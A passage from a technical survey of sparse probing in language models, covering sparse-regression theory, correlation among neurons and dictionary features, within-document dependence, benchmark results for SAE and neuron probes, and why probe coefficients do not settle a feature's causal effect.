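This implies that problems are hard only when there is an unfavorable match between the true features and the correlations. Whether neural networks produce such matches is an open question, but a randomly chosen set of true features seems a poor model of a probe, because neurons that respond to French, for example, are likely to be correlated with each other. The required sample size is also impractical. With 8 of 16,384 neurons, σ = 1 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 40 million samples before the κ factor, far more than ordinary least squares on all the neurons would need. The theorem also doesn't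 guarantee that the selected neurons are the correct ones, only that they predict well.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite two lower bounds from 2024 for random designs. Both depend on unproven conjectures and rule out only sample sizes that grow more slowly than k². They say researchers have not agreed on a candidate for a hard problem with random designs.

A fast method might instead match the best fit by using more than k features. How many it needs depends on the restricted condition number κ_r (different from the κ above), which is the largest value of ‖Xv‖₂² divided by the smallest, over unit vectors v with at most r nonzero entries. Axiotis and Sviridenko's algorithm needs on the order of k times the condition number of features. For a pair of neurons with a correlation of 0.99, the condition number is 1.99/0.01 = 199, so the guarantee allows on the order of 1,600 neurons to match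 the best fit with 8.

Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares*, give evidence that this linear dependence is unavoidable. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, can always come within a small ε of the best k-feature squared error using only

$$s=O\!\left(k\,\kappa_{s+k}^{\,1-\gamma}\right)$$

features, for any fixed γ between 0 and 1. The proof turns a graph into a regression with one feature per vertex. One row for each edge asks its two endpoints to have similar coefficients, and one row for each vertex asks for a nonzero coefficient. A k-feature fit is especially good if the graph has k vertices with few connections to the rest. Finding out whether such a group exists is believed to be hard, an assumption known as the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis.

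The result depends on that unproven hypothesis and concerns worst-case matrices, so it does not imply that a particular layer's activations are a hard case. It also concerns how well a set of features fits the observed Y, not whether the set is the true support. Lin and colleagues report that an automated system built on Google's Gemini models found the proof, and that they then verified and edited it.

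### What correlation breaks, by method

The table assumes that the true relationship is linear and involves only a few neurons, and that there are enough examples for each method to succeed if the neurons were independent. "Ranking" means scoring each neuron separately, then fitting a regression on the k highest-scoring neurons.

| Promise | Best subset selection | Lasso | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
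| Accurate predictions | Holds for any correlation | The slow rate holds for any correlation; the fast rate needs a restricted eigenvalue well above zero | Fails if ranking omits a neuron needed to correct another |
| Accurate coefficients | Weakens as near-copies become closer; impossible with exact copies | Weakens as the restricted eigenvalue shrinks | Fails if ranking omits a correlated true neuron |
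| Exact support | Holds eventually, but near-copies multiply the examples needed by about 1/(1 − ρ²) | Fails at any sample size if an irrelevant neuron is a cheaper substitute for true ones | Fails at any sample size if irrelevant neurons score higher than true ones |
| Fast computation | Not guaranteed, and correlation can make the search harder | Holds | Holds |

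## How far are neural activations from independent Gaussian data?

How far activations are from independent Gaussian data depends on which units a researcher selects from. A few huge values can dominate the coordinates of the residual stream, and some models have many MLP neurons that are nearly duplicates. SAE features are zero on most inputs, which leaves few examples to learn from. In all three cases, tokens from the same document are dependent, so the effective sample size can be much smaller than the token count.

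### The spectrum of a layer

Principal component analysis rotates activations into uncorrelated directions and sorts them by variance. If the 4,096 coordinates of a residual-stream vector were independent with equal variance, covering 90% of the variance would take about 3,700 directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the directions needed in several models, using 54,816 English words in context.

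| Model | Width | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |

Most of the counts are between a quarter and just over half of the width. The two counts of 1 are weak evidence of correlation, because one large coordinate can produce such a count even when all the coordinates are independent. If one of 4,096 independent coordinates has a standard deviation 1,000 times larger than the rest, it carries 99.6% of the variance. The paper traces the low counts to a few outlier coordinates. Scaling every column to variance 1, as Lasso users normally do, removes the effect of size and leaves only the correlations.

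For MLP neurons, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the k-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix as proportional to k^(−α). With 3,072 neurons, covering 80% of the variance takes 64% of the directions if α = 0.5, 18% if α = 1 and 4% if α = 1.2. When α is large, many combinations of neurons hardly vary. This harms the Lasso's guarantees only if some of those combinations are concentrated on a few neurons, and the eigenvalues alone don't determine whether they are.

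### Near-copies among MLP neurons

Pairwise correlations are more direct evidence. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, measured them in the first, middle and last blocks of two models, using 10,000 examples from the yes-or-no question set BoolQ. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, 907,352 pairs of neurons had an absolute correlation of at least 0.8, compared with 21,644 in Llama-2-7B. If the neurons and the 10,000 examples were independent, no pair would have a correlation that strong.

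The three Llama layers have 11,008 neurons each, so about one within-layer pair in 8,400 is this close. That averages 1.3 close partners per neuron, but the pairs may be spread unevenly. For example, a single group of about 1,350 neurons that all correlated with each other would account for every close pair in Phi-2.

The counts also depend on how the model is run. Loading Phi-2 with 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights reduced its count by 17%, so it makes sense to measure correlations at the precision the probe will use.

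Even one such pair limits the restricted eigenvalue, since κ² is at most 1 − ρ when two neurons have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0.8 therefore makes the Lasso's fast-rate bound at least five times its ideal value in that layer. Pairwise correlations give only an upper limit on κ², because a combination of several neurons may vary less than any combination of two.

### Co-activation of dictionary features

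SAE features are different because two rare features seldom fire on the same token. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counted joint firings between features in adjacent layers. For layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs fired together 10 times or fewer in 2 million tokens. The share was 86% in 10 million tokens.

Sparsity alone could produce such counts. Two independent features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens would fire together on about 10 tokens in 10 million. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens and never together, their correlation is about −0.01, so most pairs of reasonably common features are close to uncorrelated. The counts are not informative for very rare features, since two features that fired only on the same 10 tokens would have a correlation of 1. The counted pairs also span two layers, whereas a probe usually selects features from one.

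Researchers more often measure the angle between two dictionary directions, which requires no text. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) did this for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. The paper did not find a very large fraction of such features overall, but it did find a meaningful fraction in the image model Inception-v1.

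These nearly parallel directions may not correspond to positively correlated columns. Within a single SAE, the sparsity penalty discourages two features from firing on the same inputs, while the standard objective does not directly penalise parallel directions, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out. Two nearly parallel features may therefore fire on different inputs and be negatively correlated. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) offers some evidence for a positive correlation, since above a cosine similarity of 0.5, the cosine explained 87% of the variation in how similarly two features fired. But each pair came from two different SAEs trained on GPT-2. Correlation between the underlying properties can also distort which directions an SAE learns, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows in toy models.

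### Huge values at one token

Residual-stream coordinates have much heavier tails than a Gaussian. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a handful of coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, mostly at a single token position, and their values barely change from one input to another. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama and Qwen models these massive activations appear only in intermediate layers, and that the affected coordinates always spike together. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama and OLMo models. Training choices also affect the outliers, which were absent from a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser.

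Spikes that occur on the same tokens create correlation that scaling doesn't remove. Suppose two coordinates are independent with variance 1, except that both jump by 1,000 on the same 1% of tokens. Their correlation over all tokens is 0.9999. Dropping those tokens brings the correlation back to zero, which is easy to do if the spikes are always at the same position.

Averaging over a passage can worsen the problem. A value of 8,000 at one token adds 80 to the average of a 100-token passage and 40 to that of a 200-token passage, so the averaged coordinate mostly measures passage length. A probe could then appear to detect any property that is more common in short texts.

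MLP neurons don't receive these huge values directly, because each layer first normalises its input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* shows that normalisation turns the spiking tokens into sparse, nearly constant vectors. An MLP neuron should therefore produce almost the same activation at such a token in every text.

### Features that are usually zero

A feature that fires on 1% of texts provides about 10 informative examples per 1,000 texts on average, and usually between 4 and 17. The other 990 or so texts provide almost no information about the feature's coefficient, because changing the coefficient would not change the predictions for them. Some SAE features are more common. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features that fire on more than 10% of tokens.

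Omidiran and Wainwright prove that rare firing limits every method by considering an easier problem, in which a researcher knows every coefficient except the sign of one. The best evidence for that sign is the average over the n₁ examples on which the feature fires, which has a standard error of σ/√n₁. If the coefficient is 0.5σ and the feature fires 10 times, with a strength of about 1 each time, the researcher will get the sign wrong 6% of the time.

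Picking the feature out of 16,384 candidates takes far more examples. As with the weak neuron earlier, its estimate has to beat an irrelevant one about 4.1 standard errors from zero. To have an even chance, the feature needs about 67 firings, or about 6,700 examples at a 1% firing rate.

Rare features also produce larger chance correlations than Gaussian ones. Suppose 16,384 independent features each fire on exactly 10 of 1,000 texts. By chance, about 11,000 pairs will fire together on at least 3 texts, which gives them a sample correlation of at least 0.29. If the features were Gaussian instead, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.18.

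### How far the theory covers sparse and heavy-tailed columns

Spikes and zeros in the activations do not affect the prediction bound for best subset selection or the Lasso's slow-rate bound, as long as the noise is well behaved.

Support recovery is more delicate. Omidiran and Wainwright explain that the Lasso's threshold survives random zeros in a Gaussian matrix because the number of irrelevant features limits the Lasso more than the loss of signal does. But the share γ of nonzero entries may shrink only very slowly as the problem grows. They offer this example of an allowed rate:

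$$\gamma=\left[\frac{\log\log(d-k)}{\log(d-k)}\right]^{1/6}.$$

For 8 true features among 16,384, this gives 78%, and with a billion candidates it still gives 73%. The theorem covers a 1% firing rate only as a constant while the number of candidates grows without limit, and it doesn't establish how large the problem must be before the threshold becomes accurate.

The theorem also demands larger coefficients as γ falls. The smallest coefficient must be much larger than

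$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(d-k)}{\log(d-k)}}\right).$$

For the same problem, this is 2.4λ when γ = 1 and 138λ when γ = 0.01. The theorem is asymptotic, so these figures aren't exact requirements, but they show how quickly the guarantee weakens as γ shrinks.

Theorems for sub-Gaussian columns formally apply more broadly, because any bounded column is sub-Gaussian, and that includes every activation a computer can store. But the constants in these theorems get worse as the bound grows relative to the standard deviation. For example, an on-off feature that is on for 1% of inputs is about 10 standard deviations above its mean when on.

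### Tokens from the same document

A "whale" feature stays active for many tokens in a document about whales. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this kind of persistence in two language models. After an SAE feature fired, the signal along its direction faded more slowly in natural documents than in a shuffled control. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) similarly attributes correlations between activations at different positions to latent features that the positions share more often than chance would predict.

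The standard correction is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to groups of similar prompts. For m tokens per document and a correlation of r between tokens in the same document,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With 1,000 documents of 100 tokens each and r = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 9,200 independent ones. Extending every document to 1,000 tokens gives a million tokens but an effective sample of only about 9,900. Adding documents would help far more. When r = 1, each document counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes the same for groups of test questions.

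This formula applies to the average of one quantity. A probe depends on the covariance between a neuron and the noise in the label, so the relevant r is the product of two correlations within a document, one for the neuron's activations and one for the noise. If both are 0.5, r is 0.25 and the 100,000 tokens give about as much information as 3,900 independent ones. If the noise is independent from token to token, r is zero and the effective sample size remains 100,000, however correlated the neuron's activations are. The problem is therefore most serious for labels such as "is French", which are the same for a whole document, so the probe tends to repeat its errors across its tokens. It should be milder for parts of speech, which change from word to word.

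Measured design effects vary widely. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) estimated the share of sentences scoring below a cutoff, using 14,041 news sentences from 946 documents and a score from a model that tags names. Sampling whole documents instead of separate sentences cut the effective sample size for this estimate by factors of 3.1, 2.1 and 1.6 at cutoffs of 80%, 90% and 95%. The dependence was much stronger in one measurement from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which used text that a model had generated. Treating the rows as independent there would have overstated the effective sample size by a factor of more than 100.

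A single r is also a simplification. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the correlation between activations at different positions depends on where in the text they are, and that the activations take up more dimensions as the text goes on. The first 100 tokens of each document may therefore not be representative of the rest.

Averaging each passage into one row, as Gurnee and colleagues did for languages, avoids counting its tokens as separate evidence. But it makes the finding less specific because, as they point out, an average cannot distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs.

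### Labels that overlap

The noise in a yes-or-no label is not Gaussian, but this is a fairly mild departure from the Gaussian assumption. If the label is 0 or 1 and the linear model gives the true probability of a 1, the noise always lies in an interval of length 1. Its tails are then no heavier than those of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is enough for many proofs. The assumption that the probability is linear in a few activations is much more doubtful.

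Overlap between labels is harder to deal with. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for neurons that respond to politicians. If every text in the dataset is a person's name, a neuron for political content works as well as one for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, a neuron for people works almost as well, because few random tokens refer to people who aren't politicians. The labels "politician" and "person" have a correlation of 0.98 if the dataset is half politicians and half random tokens, and 2% of the random tokens refer to people.

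Adding the obvious counterexamples may not be enough. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of politicians, other people, and political texts that mention nobody. Every example is then about a person, about politics or both, so

$$\text{politician}=\text{person}+\text{political}-1.$$

When a dataset has three equal groups of texts, about people only, politics only, and both, a neuron for people and a neuron for politics can together replace a politician neuron exactly. If a fourth group of the same size is added, with neither people nor politics, the two neurons explain only two thirds of the variance of the politician label. Researchers can therefore partly control correlations through their choice of texts, but the resulting correlations may not match those in ordinary text.

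### What a researcher can measure first

Several of these departures can be measured before anyone fits a probe:

1. **Count the documents**, and estimate the within-document correlation of each candidate feature and of the label. The correlation of the noise has to wait until there is a fitted model.
2. **Count the firings of each feature**, and compare its largest value with its standard deviation. A feature that fires only 10 times can't support much of a claim.
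3. **Tabulate the labels against each other**, to find properties that nearly coincide in the chosen texts.
4. **Compute the correlation matrix of the features.** *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) did this over 100 million tokens without storing the activations, which would have taken 36 petabytes. It kept only running sums of each neuron's values, their squares and their pairwise products, and left out padding, beginning-of-sequence and new-line tokens. For 16,384 neurons, the matrix of products takes about 1 gigabyte.
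5. **Summarise the spectrum.** *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) uses the effective rank, exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal component. It equals the number of directions if all have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it.

Activations cluster around a dominant mean direction, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, so a layer's spectrum can look almost one-dimensional if the mean isn't subtracted. Small samples can also make activations look lower-dimensional than they are. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) averages the effective rank over batches of tokens, and a batch's rank can't exceed its number of tokens. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, analysed groups of at most eleven prompts, whose activations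 span at most ten dimensions. As they note, this doesn't mean that the whole population of activations spans so few.

The conditions that matter most for the Lasso, the irrepresentable condition and the restricted eigenvalue condition, are harder to check, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of either on neural activations. Papers that rely on them tend to assume they hold, as *REALM* (2026) does for a method that fits a separate sparse linear model in each of several regimes. A researcher could repeat Zhao and Yu's experiment with a real layer's correlation matrix in place of random ones, and test the irrepresentable condition on thousands of randomly chosen sets of 8 neurons. Each set would take only a small matrix calculation. The set of neurons that are actually relevant may be less likely to satisfy the condition than a random set, though, because its neurons are likely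 to be correlated.

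## What have sparse probes of language models shown?

Gurnee and colleagues introduced sparse probing, in which a probe of a language model may use at most k neurons. They tested over 100 yes-or-no properties in ten categories, such as the language of a passage, the programming language of a file, parts of speech and the occupations of people named in the text. The seven Pythia models in the study ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper describes six ways to choose the neurons:

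- **Mean difference** ranks each neuron by the gap between its average activations on positive and negative examples.
- **The F-statistic** compares that gap with the neuron's spread within each class.
- **Mutual information** estimates how much each neuron reveals about the label on its own.
- **l1 logistic regression** fits all the candidates together and keeps those with the largest coefficients.
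- **Adaptive thresholding** fits a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest coefficients and repeats with fewer neurons.
- **Optimal sparse probing** uses cutting planes to look for the best set of k.

The researchers fitted a new logistic regression to the neurons chosen by each method. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive examples that the probe flags). The table gives average scores on held-out data, using the best layer for each model and property. It leaves out adaptive thresholding, which the researchers used to study larger values of k.

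| Method | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| l1 logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

A probe that uses a single well-chosen neuron does surprisingly well. For comparison, if one passage in nine is French, a probe that calls every passage French has an F1 of only 0.2. Randomly chosen neurons also carry a lot of information, but the choice may not have been entirely random. According to the paper, every experiment began by keeping only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, so the random neurons were presumably drawn from those.

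### What the exact solver proved

Optimal sparse probing solves the hard search problem described earlier exactly, but its proofs of optimality cover only a small part of a layer. To save time, the researchers gave the solver only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference. There are 537 million ways to choose 8 neurons from 50, compared with 1.3 × 10²⁹ from all 16,384 in the layer. The filter would also remove suppressed neurons, which improve a probe only in combination with others. Finding such neurons is one of the main advantages of searching over sets.

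Each run also had a 60-second limit. Gurnee and colleagues report that runs often reached it, especially for larger k, so many of the selected sets were not proven optimal. Even a completed proof applies only to the solver's own objective, which was the hinge loss of a support vector machine plus an l2 penalty on the coefficients. The researchers often had to set this penalty fairly high to make the solver converge.

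These restrictions may explain why l1 logistic regression, which could choose from 1,024 neurons, scored slightly higher than the exact method at k = 8, so the result is weak evidence about exact search in general. The paper recommends using fast methods to find promising neurons and layers, then exact methods to check and improve the result. This seems sensible as long as the first filter is not too narrow.

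### Similar scores from different neurons

All the methods except random choice scored between 0.886 and 0.906 at k = 8. They could have chosen nearly the same neurons, or very different neurons that predict equally well.

Correlated neurons would easily produce the second pattern. Suppose 50 neurons each equal a shared French signal plus independent noise with the same variance as the signal, so any two have a correlation of 0.5. One neuron explains 50% of the signal's variance, and the average of any 8 explains 89%. All 537 million sets of 8 are equally good. Two methods that chose sets of 8 at random would share 1.3 neurons on average. Their scores would still be identical and would rise with k, as in the table.

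There is some evidence that the methods chose different sets of neurons. Every method ends with a logistic regression on the chosen neurons, so identical sets should have given essentially identical scores. Mean difference scored 0.890 and l1 logistic regression scored 0.906, so their sets differed for at least some properties. The l1 method also went from the worst of the five at k = 1 to the best at k = 8. Redundancy would produce this pattern, since a method that scores neurons separately can select several near-copies, while a joint fit favours neurons that add new information. However, the comparison reports only scores and running times, so it doesn't show how much the sets overlapped.

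More direct evidence of redundancy comes from two-word phrases such as "social security". In the early layers of Pythia-1B, Gurnee and colleagues usually found one to five neurons that detected a phrase notably better than the rest, but all of the top 50 still had high F1 scores. The best single neuron is therefore a poor guide to how many neurons carry the information. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues suggest iterative pruning, which removes the selected neurons and reruns the probe until no useful neurons remain.

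### Properties without a short list

Some properties could not be predicted well from a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues expected to find a "falsehood" neuron by comparing true and false completions of factual sentences. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected something like how improbable the completion was under the model, rather than falsehood.

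The initial filter also kept 1,024 neurons, so if it applied here, the improvement may have stopped at 1,024 because the probe had no more candidates. Either way, a list of 8 neurons would be a bad summary. The number of examples needed scales with k log(d/k), which is about 2,800 for 1,024 neurons out of 16,384, compared with 61 for 8.

Word prefixes and suffixes also lacked a sparse representation, although probes using many neurons detected them fairly accurately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that dedicated neurons are unnecessary because a prefix or suffix is a property of a single token and is already present in the token's embedding.

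Detecting a property can also take several neurons without involving the whole layer. In one layer, three neurons each responded to "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. A probe for "athlete" may also improve as k increases to five, but because the model has a separate neuron for each of five sports. Checking which neurons fire together can distinguish these cases, since only one sport neuron should fire for each athlete.

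### SAE features and strong baselines

If neurons mix unrelated properties, dictionary features might make better candidates. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The researchers encoded the residual-stream vector at the last token of each text with a sparse autoencoder. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose means differed most between the two classes and fitted an l1-penalised logistic regression to them.

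For comparison, they trained five kinds of probe directly on the residual-stream vector: l2-penalised logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they then selected the method with the highest validation AUC, first from these five alone and then with SAE probes added. With SAE probes available, they selected one on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly.

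The researchers had expected SAE features to help most when the data were poor. They tested probes with as few as 2 training examples, heavily unbalanced classes and randomly flipped labels, but found no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain why two earlier groups had reported better results for SAE probes than they did. Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage on one dataset in 2024, using each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled features this way on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the competing probes included one that learned which tokens to attend to.

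Gallifant and colleagues reported an advantage for SAE probes in 2025 after pooling tokens, converting each feature to on or off, and using the entire dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues note that the competing probes in that study saw only one token, and that switching to on-or-off features didn't significantly help in their own tests. They acknowledge that further tuning might still make SAE probes better than the alternatives, but add that even a perfect set of features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

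These results measure prediction, so they are only weak evidence of whether an SAE probe picks the right features. A probe limited to 16 features cannot combine thousands of weak signals the way a probe on the whole vector can. SAE probes may also lose information before selection begins, because an SAE does not reconstruct activations perfectly.

One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, where it did not fire on the phrase at all. In the English data, the labels "mentions a living room" and "contains the English words *living room*" were identical, so the probe could not distinguish them, just as the earlier dataset of names could not separate politicians from political content.

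In a task that involved distinguishing human text from ChatGPT's, a feature with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A list of named features made this flaw easy to notice, but running an ordinary logistic regression on other text and looking at where it responded most also revealed it.

SAE features did better in one test with bad labels. The dataset contained grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and about 25% of the labels in a sample differed from the majority vote of three language models. All the classifiers were about equally accurate overall when judged by that vote, but on the disputed sentences a single SAE feature was the most accurate, followed by a probe with 128 features and then by logistic regression on the whole vector, possibly because a single feature has less freedom to fit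 mistakes in the training labels.

### Neurons and transcoder features

In October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* returned to probing neurons, using the same 113 tasks. A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP layer, using a few active features from a much larger dictionary. The paper treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate candidates and selected among them by mean difference, as described earlier.

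Neurons matched or beat transcoder features in all nine comparisons, at every number of features reported. For Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC with one feature was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for the transcoder. With 16 features, the averages were 0.919 and 0.907. With one feature, neurons did better on 70 tasks, the transcoder did better on 18, and they tied on 25.

The gap is probably more reliable than the scores. Both averages are too high because the best layer for each task was chosen by its test AUC. The paper also reports two different sets of averages. For Llama 3.1 8B, neurons score 0.883 in one set and 0.856 in the other, though they beat the transcoder in both.

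The transcoders did outperform neurons on two-word phrases. The paper extended this test to 1,500 phrases, and neurons still reached an average AUC of 0.988. It then examined the single text that activated each selected feature most strongly. For Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the target phrase for 75.6% of the selected transcoder features but almost none of the selected neurons.

The choice of negative examples helps explain why neurons scored so well. To detect "social security", a probe only had to separate it from texts with only one of the two words, such as "national security" or "social media". A neuron could do that perfectly and still fire most strongly on unrelated text that wasn't in the probing data.

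Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B also had about the same AUC, but the top text contained the phrase for 21.7% of the features selected from one and only 2.6% of those selected from the other. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same problem with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95 on the probing data, but in ordinary text less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

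### Would another sample give the same list?

A simple way to test a list of 8 neurons is to repeat the selection on new texts and count how many neurons appear on both lists. The scores above cannot replace this test, because they would be the same even if the list changed with every sample.

In the earlier example of 8 true neurons with near-copies, a researcher with 28,084 passages would in theory pick the wrong member of a given pair 12% of the time. Two researchers with separate samples of that size would agree on 6.3 of the 8 neurons on average, but their complete lists would match only about 15% of the time. For the 50 interchangeable neurons, the expected overlap could be as low as 1.3 neurons, even though both probes would predict equally well. A fair test requires two samples with different documents, not just different tokens from the same documents.

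Agreement would not prove that a list is correct, because a method such as ranking by mean difference can miss the same suppressed neuron every time. Stability selection, covered in a later section, uses repeated selection to limit the number of false features, but it requires its own assumptions.

Dictionary features add another source of variation, because retraining the dictionary can change the candidate features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. It counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had a feature with similar input and output directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for each.

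| Features in each transcoder | Shared features | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% |

In the largest transcoders, about 98% of features had no close match in the other training run. In the smallest, 7,600 of the 9,800 shared features closely matched a single neuron, which may be why they recurred. Eight features reported from a million-feature transcoder may therefore be directions that a separately trained transcoder doesn't contain.

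These figures describe whole dictionaries, but the features that probes select may be more stable than average. In the largest transcoders, shared features fire more often than others, and selecting by mean difference also favours features that fire often on the positive examples. A feature without a close match might correspond to a combination of several features in the other transcoder. Neurons don't have this problem, because the network itself determines them.

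### What a selected feature does

Even consistently selecting the correct features does not show what those features do in the network. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues proved that the data used to select features does not necessarily determine how deleting or strengthening a feature will affect the network.

Let H be the model's activations on a prompt and F(H) its output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activations. For a small edit, the average change in the output is approximately

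$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\right],$$

where the gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation. Guo and colleagues call α the intervention attribution. Their proposition has three main premises:

1. The output is a smooth function of the activations, and the intervention affects it only by adding the edit. The probe's target is this same output, possibly rescaled and with noise added.
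2. If F is a possible function, so is F plus any linear function and constant.
3. The average edit is not a combination of differences between observed activations.

Under these premises, the same observations are compatible with any value of α, positive, negative or zero. So no correlation, mean difference, statistical test or probe coefficient computed from them can determine even the sign of the effect.

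To see why, suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and the output equals B. Deleting A would have no effect. Now suppose the output is instead B + c(A − B) for some number c. Every observation is the same as before, because A − B is always zero, but raising A alone by one unit changes the output by c, which could be any number. The general proof replaces A − B with any linear function that is constant over the observed activations but changes under the average edit.

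In a similar example from Guo and colleagues, the output depends only on B. A probe that reads only A predicts that raising A by one unit will raise the output by one unit, but the true effect is zero.

The second premise matters most for sparse estimation. If F is linear with at most k nonzero coefficients, adding another linear function may produce more than k, so the premise fails. This is why the coefficients can be recovered from fewer examples than neurons, provided that the design matrix meets the conditions of the recovery theorems. But the output of a deep network is unlikely to be a sparse linear function of one layer's activations. Sparsity also would not help with exact copies.

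The third premise often holds in small samples. In a model with 4,096 residual-stream coordinates, ten token positions give 40,960 activations, so the differences between prompts can span every direction only if there are at least 40,961 prompts. In the paper's small groups of prompts, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of the observed differences. A larger sample could cover more directions, although near-copies would still make some effects hard to estimate.

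The first premise favors probes because it assumes they predict the model's own output. A probe for French instead predicts a label of the text, so its data may contain nothing about what the model did next.

### What gradients and ablations add

Anyone with access to the network's weights can compute the gradient, so the proposition doesn't make α unknowable. Guo and colleagues use gradients to split the error of a linear probe's prediction into three parts:

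- **Curvature:** the slope that the probe fits across prompts can differ from the model's average sensitivity to a small change. This part is zero if the output is linear in the activations.
- **Omitted variables:** the activation that the probe reads varies along with others that the edit leaves alone. This part accounts for the whole error in the example with exact copies.
- **Varying edits:** deleting a feature is a larger edit on prompts where the feature is more active, and the model may be more or less sensitive on those prompts. This part is zero for steering, which adds the same vector every time.

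They measured the error in four language models with SAEs, on eleven tasks such as naming a country's capital or language. For features selected by a statistical importance test, the median intervention attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model, so the coefficient typically overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 40.

The researchers also deleted single features and compared the effects with the gradient's and the probe's predictions. Among deletions that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because the researchers counted predictions of zero effect as wrong. It read only the last token, so it predicted zero effect for any feature that never fired there.

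Gradients also helped choose features. Ranking the selected features by gradient put the one whose steering changed the output most in first place in 16 of 28 comparisons. The importance test did so in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. However, gradients describe the effects of small changes. When the researchers steered a feature at five times its maximum observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half of the actual effect for most features.

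Ablation, which sets a feature to zero or to its average value, directly measures the effect of a large change. When Gurnee and colleagues set single French neurons to zero, the average loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on text in other languages barely changed. A neuron in the larger model can therefore detect French very well even though the model hardly depends on it.

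A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one. Gurnee and colleagues also ablated single neurons that predicted people's gender, occupation or whether they were alive, and the model's ability to answer questions about these facts barely changed. They suggest that the neurons may only respond to a fact the model has already computed, or that other neurons may do the same job. Ablating a group of neurons can help distinguish these explanations. If a model recognises French whenever either of two neurons fires, it loses that ability only when both are removed.

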